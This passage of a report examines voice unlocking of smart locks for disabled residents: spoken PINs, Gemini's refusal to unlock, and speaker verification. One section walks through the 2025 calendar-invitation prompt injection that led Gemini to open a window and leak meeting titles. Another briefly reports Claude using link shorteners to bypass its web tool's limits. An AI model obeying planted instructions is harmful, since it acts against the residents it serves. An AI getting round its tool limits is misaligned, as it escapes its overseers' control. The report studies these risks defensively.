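Suppose, as an extreme case, that a recogniser always understands eight of the ten digits when a resident says them and never understands the other two. Its average accuracy is 80% per digit, so the formula gives a 79% chance of success within three tries. But only 41% of randomly chosen codes avoid both bad digits. Those codes work on the first try, and the rest never work, however many tries the resident gets.

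To prevent this kind of failure, the resident or an installer could test all ten digits several times during setup and choose a code from those the recogniser identifies reliably. Eight usable digits allow 4,096 possible codes, and even a guesser who knew which digits to leave out would have only about seven chances in 10,000 of getting the code right. This does not help when the errors come from tiredness or a blocked nose, which can make every digit unclear for a whole day. Repeating the code then achieves little and may trigger the lockout.

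A published word error rate is not a reliable guide to the value of *p*. A service with a 52% error rate on severe dysarthria may recognise more or less than 48% of digits correctly. Digits could be easier than sentences, because a recogniser set to expect a code has only ten words to choose from. Alsayegh and Masood note that systems limited to a small set of commands may make different errors, but their own test cannot show how, because they left out utterances of one or two words to concentrate on connected speech. Digits could also be harder, because they come without context. Before Nguyen and colleagues trained their recogniser, it made more errors on the project's repeated prompts, many of them short commands, than on new sentences. The only safe way to find *p* for a particular resident is to have them read digits to the speaker they will use, from the place where they will use it.

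Cohn and colleagues note that voice assistants often allow a fixed time for an answer and can cut off people who speak slowly, as many people with dementia do. A resident who pronounces all four digits clearly may still fail because the assistant stopped listening after the third.

### Codes that people forget

Users also have to remember the code. Participants in Ponticello and colleagues' interviews worried about forgetting their codes or mixing up the codes for different services. Some said they would change only the last digit from one service to the next, as they did with passwords. One predicted that a person's door code would also be "your four-digit PIN for your debit card". A reused PIN is easier to remember, but anyone who overhears it at the door also learns the PIN for the debit card.

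Security advice makes the problem worse for people with memory loss. Schlage recommends changing the PIN at regular intervals, and the *Amazon Alexa Guide* from Abode, another home security company, reports that Amazon recommends changing it every 90 days. A person in the early stages of dementia may remember a number they have used for years but be unable to learn a new one four times a year. If they try the old number three times, they lose voice unlocking. Such a resident would often be safer keeping one code and changing it only when someone has overheard it.

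Banks met this problem when they replaced signatures with PINs. Britain kept signatures for some customers when it switched in 2006, according to SBS's *PIN-only credit cards*. Australia later did the same for some people with disabilities, particularly dementia. Alzheimer's Society's *Managing money as a person with dementia* still advises people who struggle to remember a PIN to talk to their bank, which may suggest a card that works with a signature. For people who find signing difficult, some banks can use another form of identification, such as a photo card.

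The comparison is limited because a bank can cancel a lost card and may refund a stolen payment, whereas a lock maker cannot undo a burglary. Banks still show that a company can require a PIN from nearly everyone and offer another kind of proof to customers who cannot use one. The charity also mentions contactless cards, which don't require customers to remember anything, but warns that anyone who finds one can easily use it.

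### Codes that other people overhear

A person typing a PIN can cover the keypad with a hand, but everyone nearby can hear a spoken code. The people Ponticello and colleagues interviewed worried most about being overheard. One situation they discussed was arriving home with bags of shopping and asking Alexa to unlock the front door. Most participants thought commands spoken outside the house needed stronger protection than those spoken indoors. They trusted their friends in general but not always with money, and thought children might pick up a code and use it for a prank. Some would share a code with their partner, while others worried about what the partner might do after a bad break-up.

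The participants suggested moving to another room, whispering or changing the code regularly. They were mostly young adults, with an average age of 29, and they discussed situations involving friends, partners and children but no paid carers. Their solutions suit people who can move about and speak normally. A resident who cannot get out of bed cannot go to another room. Whispering could make the recogniser fail, since Cohn and colleagues found more errors with quieter speech. And a resident who needs a carer's help to change the code in the app has to share the new code with that carer.

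Dependent residents are also more likely to be overheard saying the code. A person who rarely goes out alone unlocks the door mainly to let others in, so there is often a visitor on the doorstep when they say it, and perhaps a carer beside them. If several carers visit each day, most of them could know the code within a week. Any of them, or anyone they told, could then say it from outside a window to unlock the door, unless the system also checked the speaker's voice. The code would still stop a passing stranger, but it would no longer protect the resident from people who know the house and its routines.

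One participant suggested adding a second code for use under threat, which would start an emergency routine instead of carrying out the request. This could help someone who cannot run from an intruder, but they would have to remember another number and say it clearly while frightened. Some owners set up their homes so that the door opens without any code, which removes the protection against a neighbour shouting through the window.

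## Google's switch to Gemini and door control by voice

Google Assistant, the company's older voice agent, would open a door for anyone who said the right code. Gemini has replaced it on most Android phones and on the watches, earbuds and cars that connect to them, and it does not accept a code on those devices. Google is switching smart speakers separately and more slowly, and it is less clear whether residents can still use them to unlock a door by voice.

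### How Gemini took over from Assistant

Google Assistant gained voice control of the Nest x Yale lock, a deadbolt with a touchscreen keypad, on August 29, 2018, according to Digital Trends' *The smart-deadbolt Nest x Yale Lock now works with Google Assistant* (2018). In *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks*, a post on a forum run by the device maker Wyze, a user named Joe described unlocking a door from the car with Assistant through Android Auto, which shows a phone's apps on the dashboard screen. Assistant asked for the PIN, and the lock opened as Joe pulled into the driveway.

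Google added home controls to the Gemini phone app in November 2024, at first only on Android. Willison recorded at the time that Gemini could not perform some actions on locks and other security devices, and gave users a link to the Google Home app instead. Android Authority reported that by the general release, Gemini opened that app automatically. The exclusion had little effect on users at this stage because they could still choose Assistant.

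In August 2025 a Pixel Watch user, ElPell, posted a complaint titled *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN* on Google's support forum. ElPell had been opening a garage door by voice while cycling until Gemini became the watch's default agent. Gemini replied that it couldn't control devices that require a PIN and suggested the Google Home app. A member of Google's forum staff, signing as Daniel, confirmed that Gemini blocks actions that could compromise home security, including opening a garage door. He suggested using the Home app or switching the watch back to Assistant. ElPell switched both watch and phone back "until Gemini catches up".

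A year later Google began to withdraw that option. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Assistant Shutting Down On Mobile Devices On September 4* (2026) reproduces the email that Google sent to users in August. Starting September 4, 2026, Google would remove Assistant from phones, tablets and paired devices over several weeks, and users would not be able to switch back. Cars with Google's software built in would keep Assistant. According to Sharma's *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant* (2026), people whose phones cannot run Gemini or who live where Google does not offer it would also keep Assistant for now.

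*Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android* (Li, 2026) reported that the removal was spreading widely by September 28. A day later, Simons could no longer find the option to switch back to Assistant on three phones from different makers (*Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*, 2026). Most people in ElPell's position had therefore lost the remedy Google's staff recommended 13 months earlier.

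On a help page about talking to its agents in the car, Google promises that Gemini "will understand the same commands as Google Assistant". That may be literally true, since Gemini evidently understood ElPell's request well enough to give a reason for refusing it.

### What Gemini can do with locks in late 2026

On phones and watches, Gemini will not open a lock that meets Google's security requirement, because of two rules that Google wrote for different purposes. Developers must generally require a code or similar check for unlocking, and the Gemini app cannot complete any action on a security device that needs a PIN, according to Google's help page in April 2026. The same probably applies to garage doors, gates, motorised windows and disarming an alarm, because Google requires a code for those too. The app can still operate curtains and blinds.

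The speakers run a different product, Gemini for Home, which Google began offering in the United States on October 28, 2025. By August 2026 it was available in 20 countries, according to Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features*, but still as an early-access version that households had to opt into. Portugal was not one of them, so S.T.'s family could not yet have switched, although the newer model of his Nest Mini speaker is compatible.

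Gemini for Home can lock doors. Google's *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* includes "lock all the doors" as an example. The evidence on unlocking is weaker. The lock maker Nuki tells customers that Google Home currently supports neither locking nor unlocking by voice, and blames the switch to Gemini and its PIN limit, but does not distinguish phones from speakers. On the same page, Nuki still tells customers to set a security code and test the connection by saying "Hey Google, lock NUKI", so at least part of the page is out of date.

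Google's announcements do not show whether its speakers kept voice unlocking after the switch to Gemini. Google (2026), in release notes running to June 8, described new voice controls for ovens, humidifiers and thermostats but did not announce unlocking. *Google Home、Google ウォレットへのホームキー追加や Gemini の聞き返し改善など多数更新* (2026), from the Japanese technology site HelenTech, lists five improvements to the voice agent in the November 11 notes, none of them about locks. But release notes list changes, so Google would have had no reason to announce voice unlocking if the speakers had never lost it.

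| | Gemini on phones, watches and Android Auto | Gemini for Home on speakers and displays |
|---|---|---|
| Locking by voice | Not ruled out by Google unless the lock needs a PIN; Nuki says it does not work | Yes, in Google's own examples |
| Unlocking by voice | No; Gemini sends the user to the Google Home app | Unconfirmed; Nuki says it does not work |
| Going back to Assistant | No, since September 2026, with a few exceptions | No, once the home has switched |

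Google also limits automations, which run without anyone speaking. On January 12, 2026, it announced that automations in the Home app could arm a security system, but added "no disarm yet". It had announced no change by June 8. One likely reason for the limit is that nobody may be there to say a code when an automation runs. Disarming an alarm by mistake leaves the house unprotected, which is worse than the nuisance of arming it by mistake.

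But arming the alarm can also cause trouble for someone who cannot reach the panel. If an automation arms the alarm at ten and the night carer arrives at eleven, someone has to disarm it before the carer walks in, and the resident could not automate that step.

Gemini can create a similar problem when it runs routines on phones, because it skips any action it does not support and runs the rest. If unlocking is unsupported, a routine for a carer's arrival might turn on the hall light but leave the door locked. A resident in bed would see the light come on and could reasonably assume that the door had unlocked too.

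### When the phone screen is the only way left

After the hand-off, the user has to pick up the phone, unlock it, find the lock in the Google Home app and touch the control. Google made this easier in June 2025, when it added "one-tap entry" for smart locks. Its instructions for managing locks list a one-tap unlock setting, which someone must first turn on by touching and holding the lock's tile to reach its settings.

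Using the app takes most people a few extra seconds, or means an awkward stop at the kerb if they are on a bicycle. It also has a security advantage over a spoken code, because a visitor can overhear the code but would need the phone and a way past its screen lock to use the app. People with dysarthria who have good use of their hands may be better off, because the app works the same however they speak.

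The hand-off is a much bigger problem for someone who uses voice control because they cannot use their hands. It sends them back to the hand-operated controls they were trying to avoid. If Gemini had answered S.T. with a link on a phone screen, he would have had to call a parent, just as he did before he had the speakers.

Android's Voice Access feature lets some people who cannot touch a screen press its buttons by speaking, and other phones have similar features. Users need a phone close enough to pick up their voice, speech that it recognises, someone to set the feature up, and a way to get past the screen lock. A task that would take one request to a voice assistant takes a series of commands, and a recognition error can interrupt any of them.

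A refusal can also be hard to interpret. In May 2026 Google said it had reduced the number of times Gemini for Home "mistakenly claims it cannot perform a supported task", such as controlling lights. A resident who hears that Gemini can't do something may therefore not know whether the cause is a permanent limit, a temporary fault or a misheard word. Trying again can help with a temporary fault but not with a permanent limit. ElPell's reply did give the PIN as the reason.

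In November 2026 Google began a public preview of a newer feature that avoids both speech and touch, a home key in Google Wallet, its app for payment cards and passes. *From easier entry to smarter savings, here's what's new in Google Home* (Alexander, 2026) announced it as "keyless entry". According to HelenTech, the door unlocks when the user taps the phone on the lock or just approaches. The man with a spinal cord injury in Li, Liu and colleagues' interviews had asked for something similar, a door that opened as he came near. A wheelchair user with a phone in a bag could get into the house unaided. The feature needs a compatible Android phone and a lock that follows Aliro, a standard for digital door keys, so many residents would have to replace their lock. It also does not help someone in bed who wants to let a visitor in.

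The people who complained about losing voice control were mostly travelling when they needed it. ElPell was on a bicycle, Joe was in a car, and another user who supported ElPell's request had a car and a motorcycle. None of them mentioned a disability. On AppleVis, a website for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, people discussing Gemini for Home in May and June 2026 found it slower than Assistant but often more helpful. Nobody there mentioned locks. One person liked asking Gemini when to walk the dogs to avoid the rain, but mainly used Alexa to control the home.

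These accounts show that some users lost a function they relied on. The claim that the loss does more harm to residents who cannot use a screen is an inference from how the hand-off works. Google's help page for the phone app describes the hand-off but does not mention such users or offer them an alternative.

### Losing a function through an update

ElPell's voice command for the garage door stopped working after Google changed the agent between the watch and the door, though neither device had changed. A resident who chose a lock because it worked with Assistant could lose voice control in the same way, years after paying for the lock and its installation.

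Households can still choose whether to switch their speakers to Gemini, but according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, a home that has switched cannot go back to Assistant. The switch applies to everyone in the home and to any compatible devices they add later. Older devices switch automatically if they become compatible. After switching, a family therefore cannot keep one compatible speaker in that home on Assistant just to control the front door.

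The person who opts in may not be the one who relies on opening the door by voice. A son might accept the invitation to get better answers to his questions, without knowing that his mother opens the door this way. Because nobody can undo the switch, the family should find out beforehand whether Gemini for Home opens their lock. The most reliable way would be to see it open the same model of lock in a home that has already switched. Otherwise they could ask the lock maker, but the maker's answer may be out of date, as Nuki's contradictory instructions show.

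The resident could also switch the lock to Alexa, which still accepts a spoken code, if the lock supports it. They would need an Amazon speaker and a relative or installer to set it up. They would also have to learn a different wake word, which may be hard for someone with memory loss.

Users who lose a function also look for ways around the limit. On the Wyze forum, another user suggested a way to trigger the lock indirectly without a PIN, and someone in the discussion got a version of it working. Joe had previously needed a code, but a workaround of this kind could let anyone whose voice the agent accepts open the door without one. If the restriction leads some households to use such a workaround, they will be less secure than they were with the spoken code.

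### Google's reasons for the limit

Google says home controls in Gemini are for convenience and "not safety- or security-critical purposes". The warning is fair, because Gemini depends on an internet connection and sometimes misunderstands requests. It is less convincing as a reason to block unlocking, because Assistant had similar weaknesses and Google let people use it to unlock doors with a code for years.

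It is also unclear how much of the limit is deliberate policy. Daniel told ElPell that Gemini "blocks" actions that could compromise security, which suggests a decision, but "No disarm yet" suggests unfinished work, at least for automations. If Google has not yet built a way for Gemini to handle PINs, voice unlocking may return. Daniel invited both forum users to send feedback but gave no date.

The best argument for not letting Gemini unlock doors is that it is vulnerable to prompt injection, which was harder with Assistant because it relied on set phrases. In 2025 researchers used instructions planted in a calendar invitation to make Gemini control home devices. Such instructions cannot make Gemini unlock a door if it has no means of doing so.

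A spoken code would also stop much of this, because someone who plants text instructing Gemini to unlock the door cannot include a code they do not know. But if the code stays in the conversation after the resident says it, text planted later could make Gemini use it again. Google could prevent that by having separate software collect the digits and send them straight to the lock maker, so that the language model never receives them.

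Planted text could still make Gemini ask the resident for the code under a pretext, and a resident who is used to saying it might comply. Separate software could reduce this risk too, by accepting digits only after playing a distinctive sound that the model cannot produce. The resident would have to notice when the sound was missing, and someone who is tired or has dementia might not. A code would protect less well against prompt injection than a complete block, but it would let a resident who cannot use a touchscreen open the door.

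## The 2025 attack that reached home devices through a calendar invitation

Prompt injection is the best argument for keeping Gemini away from locks, and it has already worked in a real home. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) describe how they used Gemini to open a window, start a boiler and turn on the lights in an apartment by sending a calendar invitation.

### How planted text becomes a command

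A language model takes in one long text. For a home agent, that text includes the maker's instructions, the resident's request and anything the agent has fetched to answer the request, such as emails or appointments. Makers can label these parts, but the labels work only as far as the model has been trained to follow them. A passage in an email that reads like an instruction can therefore change what the model does next.

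Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types malicious instructions to the model. In an indirect one, the attacker hides them in an email, document or invitation that the model reads while doing a task for someone else.

In the indirect form, an attacker only has to place text somewhere the agent will look, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). The attacker does not need access to the victim's conversation with the agent. The survey cites tests in which such attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against leading models, though the tests predate the models and defences now in use.

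Residents who depend on voice may be more exposed to this attack than other users because they have to ask the agent for the day's appointments instead of checking them on a phone. Each time they ask, the model reads whatever other people have put in the calendar.

### From the invitation to the window

The attacker needs a laptop and the victim's email address, and writes the instructions into the title of an invitation. Depending on the victim's settings, Google Calendar adds invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. The known-senders setting does not stop people the victim already knows, and Nassi and colleagues suggest that a spouse, a boss or a former friend might attack this way. A dependent resident's known senders could also include care agencies and past carers.

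Next, the resident asks Gemini what is coming up. In the version the researchers tested, a main model handled the conversation and used specialised agents for services such as the calendar, email and home devices. Google had built in two barriers. Only the main model could start a specialised agent, and each agent returned only its answer, not its working material. But the calendar agent's answer included the invitation titles, so the planted instructions reached the main model.

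Those instructions told the model to wait. The user got a reply about the week's events and thanked Gemini, which then called the home agent and opened the window. The same method worked on the boiler and the lights, and all of these attacks went through the Gemini phone app.

Other planted texts made Gemini delete an appointment, start a Zoom call that showed the user on video, and open a web address that sent the titles of six meetings to a server the researchers could read.

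Nassi and colleagues filmed the attacks on their own accounts, showing that they were possible on Google's live product, but did not report how often they worked. Google already excluded some actions on locks and doors at the time. That limit may well have held, but the researchers report no attempt to unlock a door, so the study did not test it.

### How the researchers rated the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted a method for rating cyber threats to cars. It combines the harm an attack could do with its likelihood.

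The researchers scored harm to money, daily operations, safety and privacy separately and took the worst score. They calculated likelihood by averaging six scores from 0 to 3. The home attacks scored 3 on three factors because they need only standard equipment, take less than a day to prepare and do not have to happen at a particular moment. They scored 2 on the other three because they require some computing skill, the victim's email address and a routine question from the user. Their average of 2.5 puts them in the "very likely" band, which starts at 2.4.

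The researchers rated the open window a critical risk on privacy grounds, because someone could photograph the resident through it. They scored the burglary risk one step lower and rated the boiler and the lights as high risks. They reported that 73% of the 14 attack scenarios were high risk or worse, although their written list has ten of the 14, which is 71%.

These ratings assume a user who can easily undo the attack's actions. Nassi and colleagues scored the effect on daily operations as minor for all three devices because the user can close the window or switch off the boiler. Their scale counts an action as severe if it takes significant effort to reverse, so "severe" would be the right score for someone who cannot reach the controls. That score would raise the ratings for the boiler and the lights from high to very high. Such a resident could ask Gemini to undo the action, but the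 planted text might still be in the conversation.

The researchers also estimated the risk if Google adopted a set of five defences. The risk fell to medium for the window and to low for the boiler and the lights. The researchers judged how much harder the defences would make an attack, but did not test this by attacking a defended system. The new average of the six likelihood scores is about 1.17, just inside the "unlikely" band, which ends at 1.2. One more point on any of those scores would return the window to high risk.

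### Why no code protected the window

Google requires a code to open a window by voice, and the Gemini app cannot accept one, so the attack should not have been able to open the window. Nassi and colleagues do not say how they registered the window with Google Home, but there are two likely explanations.

One possible explanation is that the window was not registered as a window. Every connected device has a type, and Google does not require a code for shutters and blinds. Its help page lists opening them as something Gemini can do. A window whose motor was registered as a shutter would open without a code.

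The other is that the window's connection to Google Home had never been certified. Google enforces the rule during certification, so a home-made connection could leave the code out.

Gemini's own rule on security devices may not have covered windows either. The wording Willison recorded in November 2024, three months before the researchers reported the attack, did not include windows among its examples of security devices, and it allowed window coverings.

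The same gap could be useful to a resident. S.T. wanted to open a window by voice, and if an installer registered the motor as a shutter, S.T. could do so without the code. So could a stranger shouting from the street or anyone able to plant text in his calendar. That might be a reasonable trade-off on the fourth floor, but on the ground floor it would be close to leaving a door unlocked.

### What Google changed

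Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on February 22, 2025. Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences, and the researchers presented the work publicly that August. In its statement in the paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

The statement describes three main changes. Gemini now asks for the user's approval before potentially risky operations, including those that control devices or pass from one app to another. It removes suspicious web links. A classifier, a separate model trained to recognise malicious instructions, filters them out of what Gemini reads. Google says it gave all users these defences before the researchers went public, and that it tested the defences by rerunning the original attacks with many variations. It does not say which home devices Gemini now needs approval to control.

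Google's June 2025 account describes two more layers of defense. Google surrounds outside material with reminders to the model to keep to the user's task, and it notifies users after it has blocked an attack, with a link to a help page. In a later post, Google wrote that no one can solve indirect prompt injection once and move on.

### How each limit holds up

A carve-out completely stops this attack for the actions it covers, but actions left off the list remain vulnerable, as with the window. A household can also create a gap itself, as the Wyze users did with their workaround for the PIN. If a home agent can use such a workaround, planted text can make it do so.

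The hand-off also protects well. Planted text might make Gemini open the Google Home app, as it made Gemini open Zoom, but the door stays locked until someone touches the control. An attacker would have to persuade the resident to touch it, and Nassi and colleagues warn that people may trust a request from Google's assistant more than the same request in a text message.

A spoken code stops the attack only if the agent does not already have the code, and the agent can get it without the resident saying it aloud. Gemini can read a user's files, emails and appointments, and it can store facts the user asks it to remember. A resident with memory loss might ask it to remember the door code. A relative might put the code in the title of a calendar entry so that a new carer can find it. Planted text could then make the agent use the code or send it to the attacker. The researchers extracted meeting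 titles in the same way. Families should keep door codes out of any calendar, note or mailbox that the agent can read.

Asking the resident to confirm stops the attack if they hear the question, realise they never asked for the window to open, and say no. But someone with hearing loss may catch only the tone of a question and say yes out of habit, and someone with memory loss may not be sure whether they asked. The question would be easier to answer if it included the source of the request, for example an invitation that arrived yesterday. Software outside the model would have to supply the source, because a model that has followed planted instructions may not identify it accurately.

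If the assistant treats a missed deadline as a refusal, people who speak slowly are safe from the attack but may also lose requests they did make. Nassi and colleagues suggest another safeguard, in which the assistant counts down to an action and offers a cancel button. The action goes ahead unless someone cancels it, so a resident who cannot speak or press a button in time cannot stop the window from opening. The researchers propose the countdown only as a last resort and left it out of their risk estimates because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack.

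They argue that nobody should rely on users to make up for a system's weaknesses, since most users are not security experts. This objection also applies to confirmations, yet both their own proposals and Google's changes include asking the user to confirm actions.

Checking the speaker's voice, which an attacker might try to imitate, would not have helped, because the resident's own thanks set off the attack.

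### Rules outside the model and judgment inside it

A lock maker's server checks the code even when planted text has misled the model. Google's reminders, by contrast, are more text for the model to weigh against the attacker's. Google's classifier is separate from Gemini, but it also relies on learned patterns, so an attacker can search for wording it misses.

A model can also get around a restriction when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's model, reached data that required a token or a fee and used link-shortening services to bypass limits in its web tool.

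*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) recommends combining fixed controls with defences that rely on the model's reasoning. When the two conflict over opening a door, the fixed control should override the model's reasoning, because one mistake can let an intruder in.

Fixed rules also have drawbacks, and some would fall on the residents who gain most from a flexible agent. One of the five defences that Nassi and colleagues propose limits the main model to one specialised agent per request. A resident who tires when speaking might want to say "check when my carer is coming and warm up the bathroom before then", which needs two agents. A related rule, which would stop an agent from unlocking doors after it has read outside content, would restrict residents in a similar way.

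Another of their defences runs each request twice, once with the outside material and once without. If the two runs lead to different actions, the assistant asks the user to confirm. This would have caught the attack that opened the window, because the window opened only when the invitation was present. But it would also flag a request to unlock the door when the calendar shows a carer's visit, because that request is meant to depend on the calendar.

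Leaving the decision to the model's judgment has not worked well in tests so far. *PromptShield Home* tested how well AI models tell real commands from other speech and text in a room. Its researchers acted out scenes in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. The 17 scored clips included conversations between people, a television, text on a screen, a yoga pose that resembled a fall, and one real fall. The right response was to do nothing in 14 clips and to act in the other three, which showed the fall and two genuine commands. None of the clips involved a calendar or an email, so the results bear only indirectly on the Gemini attack.

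| Set-up | Acted when it should not have (of 14) | Acted when it should have (of 3) | Blocked a needed action (of 3) | Asked the user (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple detectors | 14 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Video model | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Video model with speech transcripts | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Sound-and-video model with transcripts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Several models with specialist roles | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
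| A model judging between two others | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The detectors respond to wake words, body positions or words on a screen. The researchers wrote down what each detector would do instead of running it, so the first row is partly an assumption.

Most of the AI set-ups avoided nearly all the wrong actions only because they did almost nothing. The one with specialist roles blocked every clip. The sound-and-video model with transcripts asked the user every time, which would tire anyone who finds speaking hard. When the researchers ran a version of that model five times, its decision changed between runs on 16 of the 17 clips.

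All nine AI set-ups missed the real fall, which may be the most serious error in the test for a frail resident. The researchers suggest letting a motion sensor raise the alarm and using the model only to filter out false alarms, but they have not built such a system. Only three clips in the test called for action, too few for a reliable rate of wrongful refusals.

### Attacks outside research

There is little public evidence of such attacks on real homes. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*, published when the researchers presented their work in August 2025, described indirect prompt injection attacks as "exceedingly rare" but difficult to defend against. That description is more than a year old and covers these attacks in general, not just those on homes.

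Victims may also fail to recognise an attack. A light that comes on by itself looks like a fault, and few people would connect it to an invitation they received the day before. Nassi and colleagues want assistants to report every action to the user, which would at least let a resident or relative check what the assistant had done.

The researchers expect attackers to stop choosing individual victims. For example, someone could hide instructions in the name of a fake restaurant on Google Maps and reach anyone who asked Gemini for somewhere to eat nearby. The attacker would not need the resident's email address, and strict calendar settings would not prevent the attack.

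## Recognising the speaker instead of asking for a code

A spoken code doesn't work for residents whose digits the speech recogniser gets wrong, and it stops protecting any resident whose carers have overheard it. Speaker verification, which checks from the voice whether the speaker is an enrolled person, could in principle solve both problems. The agent would still have to understand the request, but the resident would have no digits to remember or pronounce, and there would be no code for anyone to overhear.

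### From a voice to a yes or no

Verification begins with enrolment, when the person says a few phrases. An encoder, a neural network that processes speech, turns the recording into a voiceprint. This is a list of numbers that reflects how the person sounds more than what they said. When someone speaks later, the encoder makes a second list from the new recording, and the software compares the two. A common measure is cosine similarity:

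score = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Here **a** is the enrolled voiceprint and **b** is the new one. The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. The system accepts the speaker if the score reaches a threshold the maker chose.

Google's smart speakers already compare voices in this way, using a feature called Voice Match. If the voice matches, Google gives the user personal results, such as their calendar, and otherwise it treats them as a guest. Google also uses Voice Match to respond to "Hey Google" and to pick out a familiar voice in a noisy room.

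A person's voice varies from one attempt to the next, and some people sound alike, so the match scores of residents and strangers overlap. Raising the threshold for acceptance rejects more strangers but also more residents. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false rejections and false acceptances are equally common. At an equal error rate of 3%, the system rejects 3% of the resident's attempts and accepts 3% of strangers' attempts. Random guessing would give 50%.

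A maker can choose a different threshold. The table shows the results at other thresholds, using the simplifying assumption that both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width. Researchers have measured equal error rates of about 3% and about 32% for people with dysarthria.

| Strangers accepted | Resident refused if the equal error rate is 3% | Resident refused if the equal error rate is 32% |
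|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 64% |
| 3% | 3% | 83% |
| 1% | 8% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 25% | 98% |

If a maker set the voice check to give each stranger a 0.03% chance of passing, the same as the chance of guessing a four-digit code in three tries, even the better system would refuse the resident 37% of the time. And while few people guess a code correctly, a brother who happens to sound like the resident might pass the voice check every day.

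### Amazon's rule for cars

Amazon already checks voices before Alexa unlocks a car, but it also asks for a code. According to Amazon's *Connected Vehicle Skills for Alexa*, when a customer asks for the car to be unlocked, Alexa identifies the voice and asks for that person's own PIN, and the car unlocks if the PIN is correct.

Alexa assigns a confidence level to its identification of a speaker. Amazon's *Add PIN Confirmation to Alexa Skills* defines level 400 as a match of both voice and PIN, and lower levels as a match by voice alone. Amazon requires level 400 for unlocking a car, so a voice match without a code is not enough. The customer can use a one-time password instead of the PIN, but this also requires an enrolled voice and a mobile phone number. The alternative without a voice check is a PIN of at least four digits that the carmaker manages.

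If Amazon applied the same rule to front doors, a carer who overheard the code couldn't use it, because their voice wouldn't match. But the door would be harder to open for a resident with unclear speech, because the system would have to recognise both the code and their voice. Suppose it recognises each digit correctly 95% of the time and the resident's voice 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. A four-digit code alone would then work on the first try 81% of the time, and the code and voice check together would work 77% of the time.

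Amazon's *Add Personalization to Your Alexa Skill* warns developers that "Personalization isn't authentication" and that they can't rely on it when they must know who is speaking. If poor sound quality stops Alexa from recognising an enrolled person, Alexa treats them as a general user of the account. In one of Amazon's examples, a guest whom Alexa doesn't recognise asks for a ride, and the ride-hailing service books it on the householder's account. An agent that controls a front door would instead need to refuse requests from anyone it doesn't recognise.

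According to Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?*, households can use voice recognition to limit who can place orders, but a mistaken order is usually easier to put right than a burglary.

### Whether dysarthria hides a person's identity

Software may be able to identify a speaker whose words a speech recogniser can't make out, because the two tasks use different information. A slurred "nine" may lose whatever distinguishes it from "five" but still carry the speaker's pitch and resonance.

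Tayebi Arasteh, Weise and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of speech pathology on automatic speaker verification*, tested the assumption with about 200 hours of recordings from more than 3,800 people, with and without speech disorders. To compare adults fairly, they drew 85 people from each group, trained a system on 68 of them and tested it on the other 17, and repeated this 20 times. The equal error rate was 2.9% for people with dysarthria and 3.1% for people without a speech disorder, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.52). In their largest experiment, with 3,000 speakers, the correlation between how intelligible people were and how often the system failed was zero.

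The researchers were studying privacy. If software can match a disordered voice as well as any other, voice locks may work for people with speech disorders, but someone could also use the software to identify patients in a hospital's anonymous recordings.

The evidence is weaker than it first appears for a severely affected resident. A speech recogniser got 69% of words right for the dysarthria group and 74% for the comparison group, so most of these patients were probably not hard to understand. The patients averaged 63 years old and the comparison group 24, and this gap could have hidden an effect of dysarthria. Both groups wore the same type of headset, which picks up a voice far better than a smart speaker across the room does. Another speech disorder did come with a higher error rate. Among children recorded with one type of headset, the rate was 7.8% for those with a cleft lip and palate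 and 5.7% for those without.

A newer test also found almost no gap between dysarthric and other speakers, but its error rates were about ten times as high. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 encoders on TORGO, the same recordings that Alsayegh and Masood used to test speech recognition. The average equal error rate was 32.6% for mild dysarthria, 30.2% for moderate, 32.7% for severe and 31.8% for speakers without dysarthria. The small differences between the dysarthric groups probably mean little. TORGO's speakers did not all read the same prompts, as Alsayegh and Masood point out, so some of the variation may come from the words.

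An error rate near 32% is too high for a lock. It also makes the comparison between groups less informative, because a system that confuses this many ordinary voices may be missing most of what makes a voice distinctive. A disadvantage for dysarthric speakers might appear only in a system that works well for everyone else.

Some of the error comes from the choice of encoders. Five of the 12 are general speech models without a component trained to tell speakers apart. Across all the experiments in *InterBias-SV*, those five had average error rates of 33% to 42%, compared with 10% to 18% for the other seven. But they cannot account for all of the error on TORGO. Even if all five had done no better than chance there, the other seven would still have averaged about 19%, whereas all 12 together averaged 10.8% on Common Voice, a large public collection of people reading sentences.

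The recordings themselves must therefore be part of the problem. Kamel and colleagues do not establish why, but one likely reason is that TORGO contains many very short utterances, which give an encoder little speech to analyse. If so, door locks would face the same problem, because a request to open a door lasts only a second or two. The researchers also caution that they could not always confirm which version of an encoder had produced a result.

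Based on these two studies, a maker has no good reason to exclude people with dysarthria from voice verification, but it can't promise a severely affected resident that the check will work. As with spoken digits, the family would have to try it in the room where the resident will use it.

### Voices that change

Both studies compare groups of people rather than tracking how one person's voice changes through a tiring day or a progressive illness. Those changes matter more to someone with ALS, Parkinson's disease or Duchenne, because a voiceprint made in January may no longer match their voice in December.

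Some of the other experiments by Kamel and colleagues suggest how a change of voice can affect speaker recognition. The figures below are equal error rates averaged over all 12 encoders, so comparisons within each row are more useful than the absolute levels.

| Change in the voice | Usual voice both times | Changed voice both times | Enrolled in the usual voice, checked in the changed one |
|---|---|---|---|
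| Fearful | 8.3% | 19.1% | 25.6% |
| Slowed | 10.8% | 16.7% | 35.0% |
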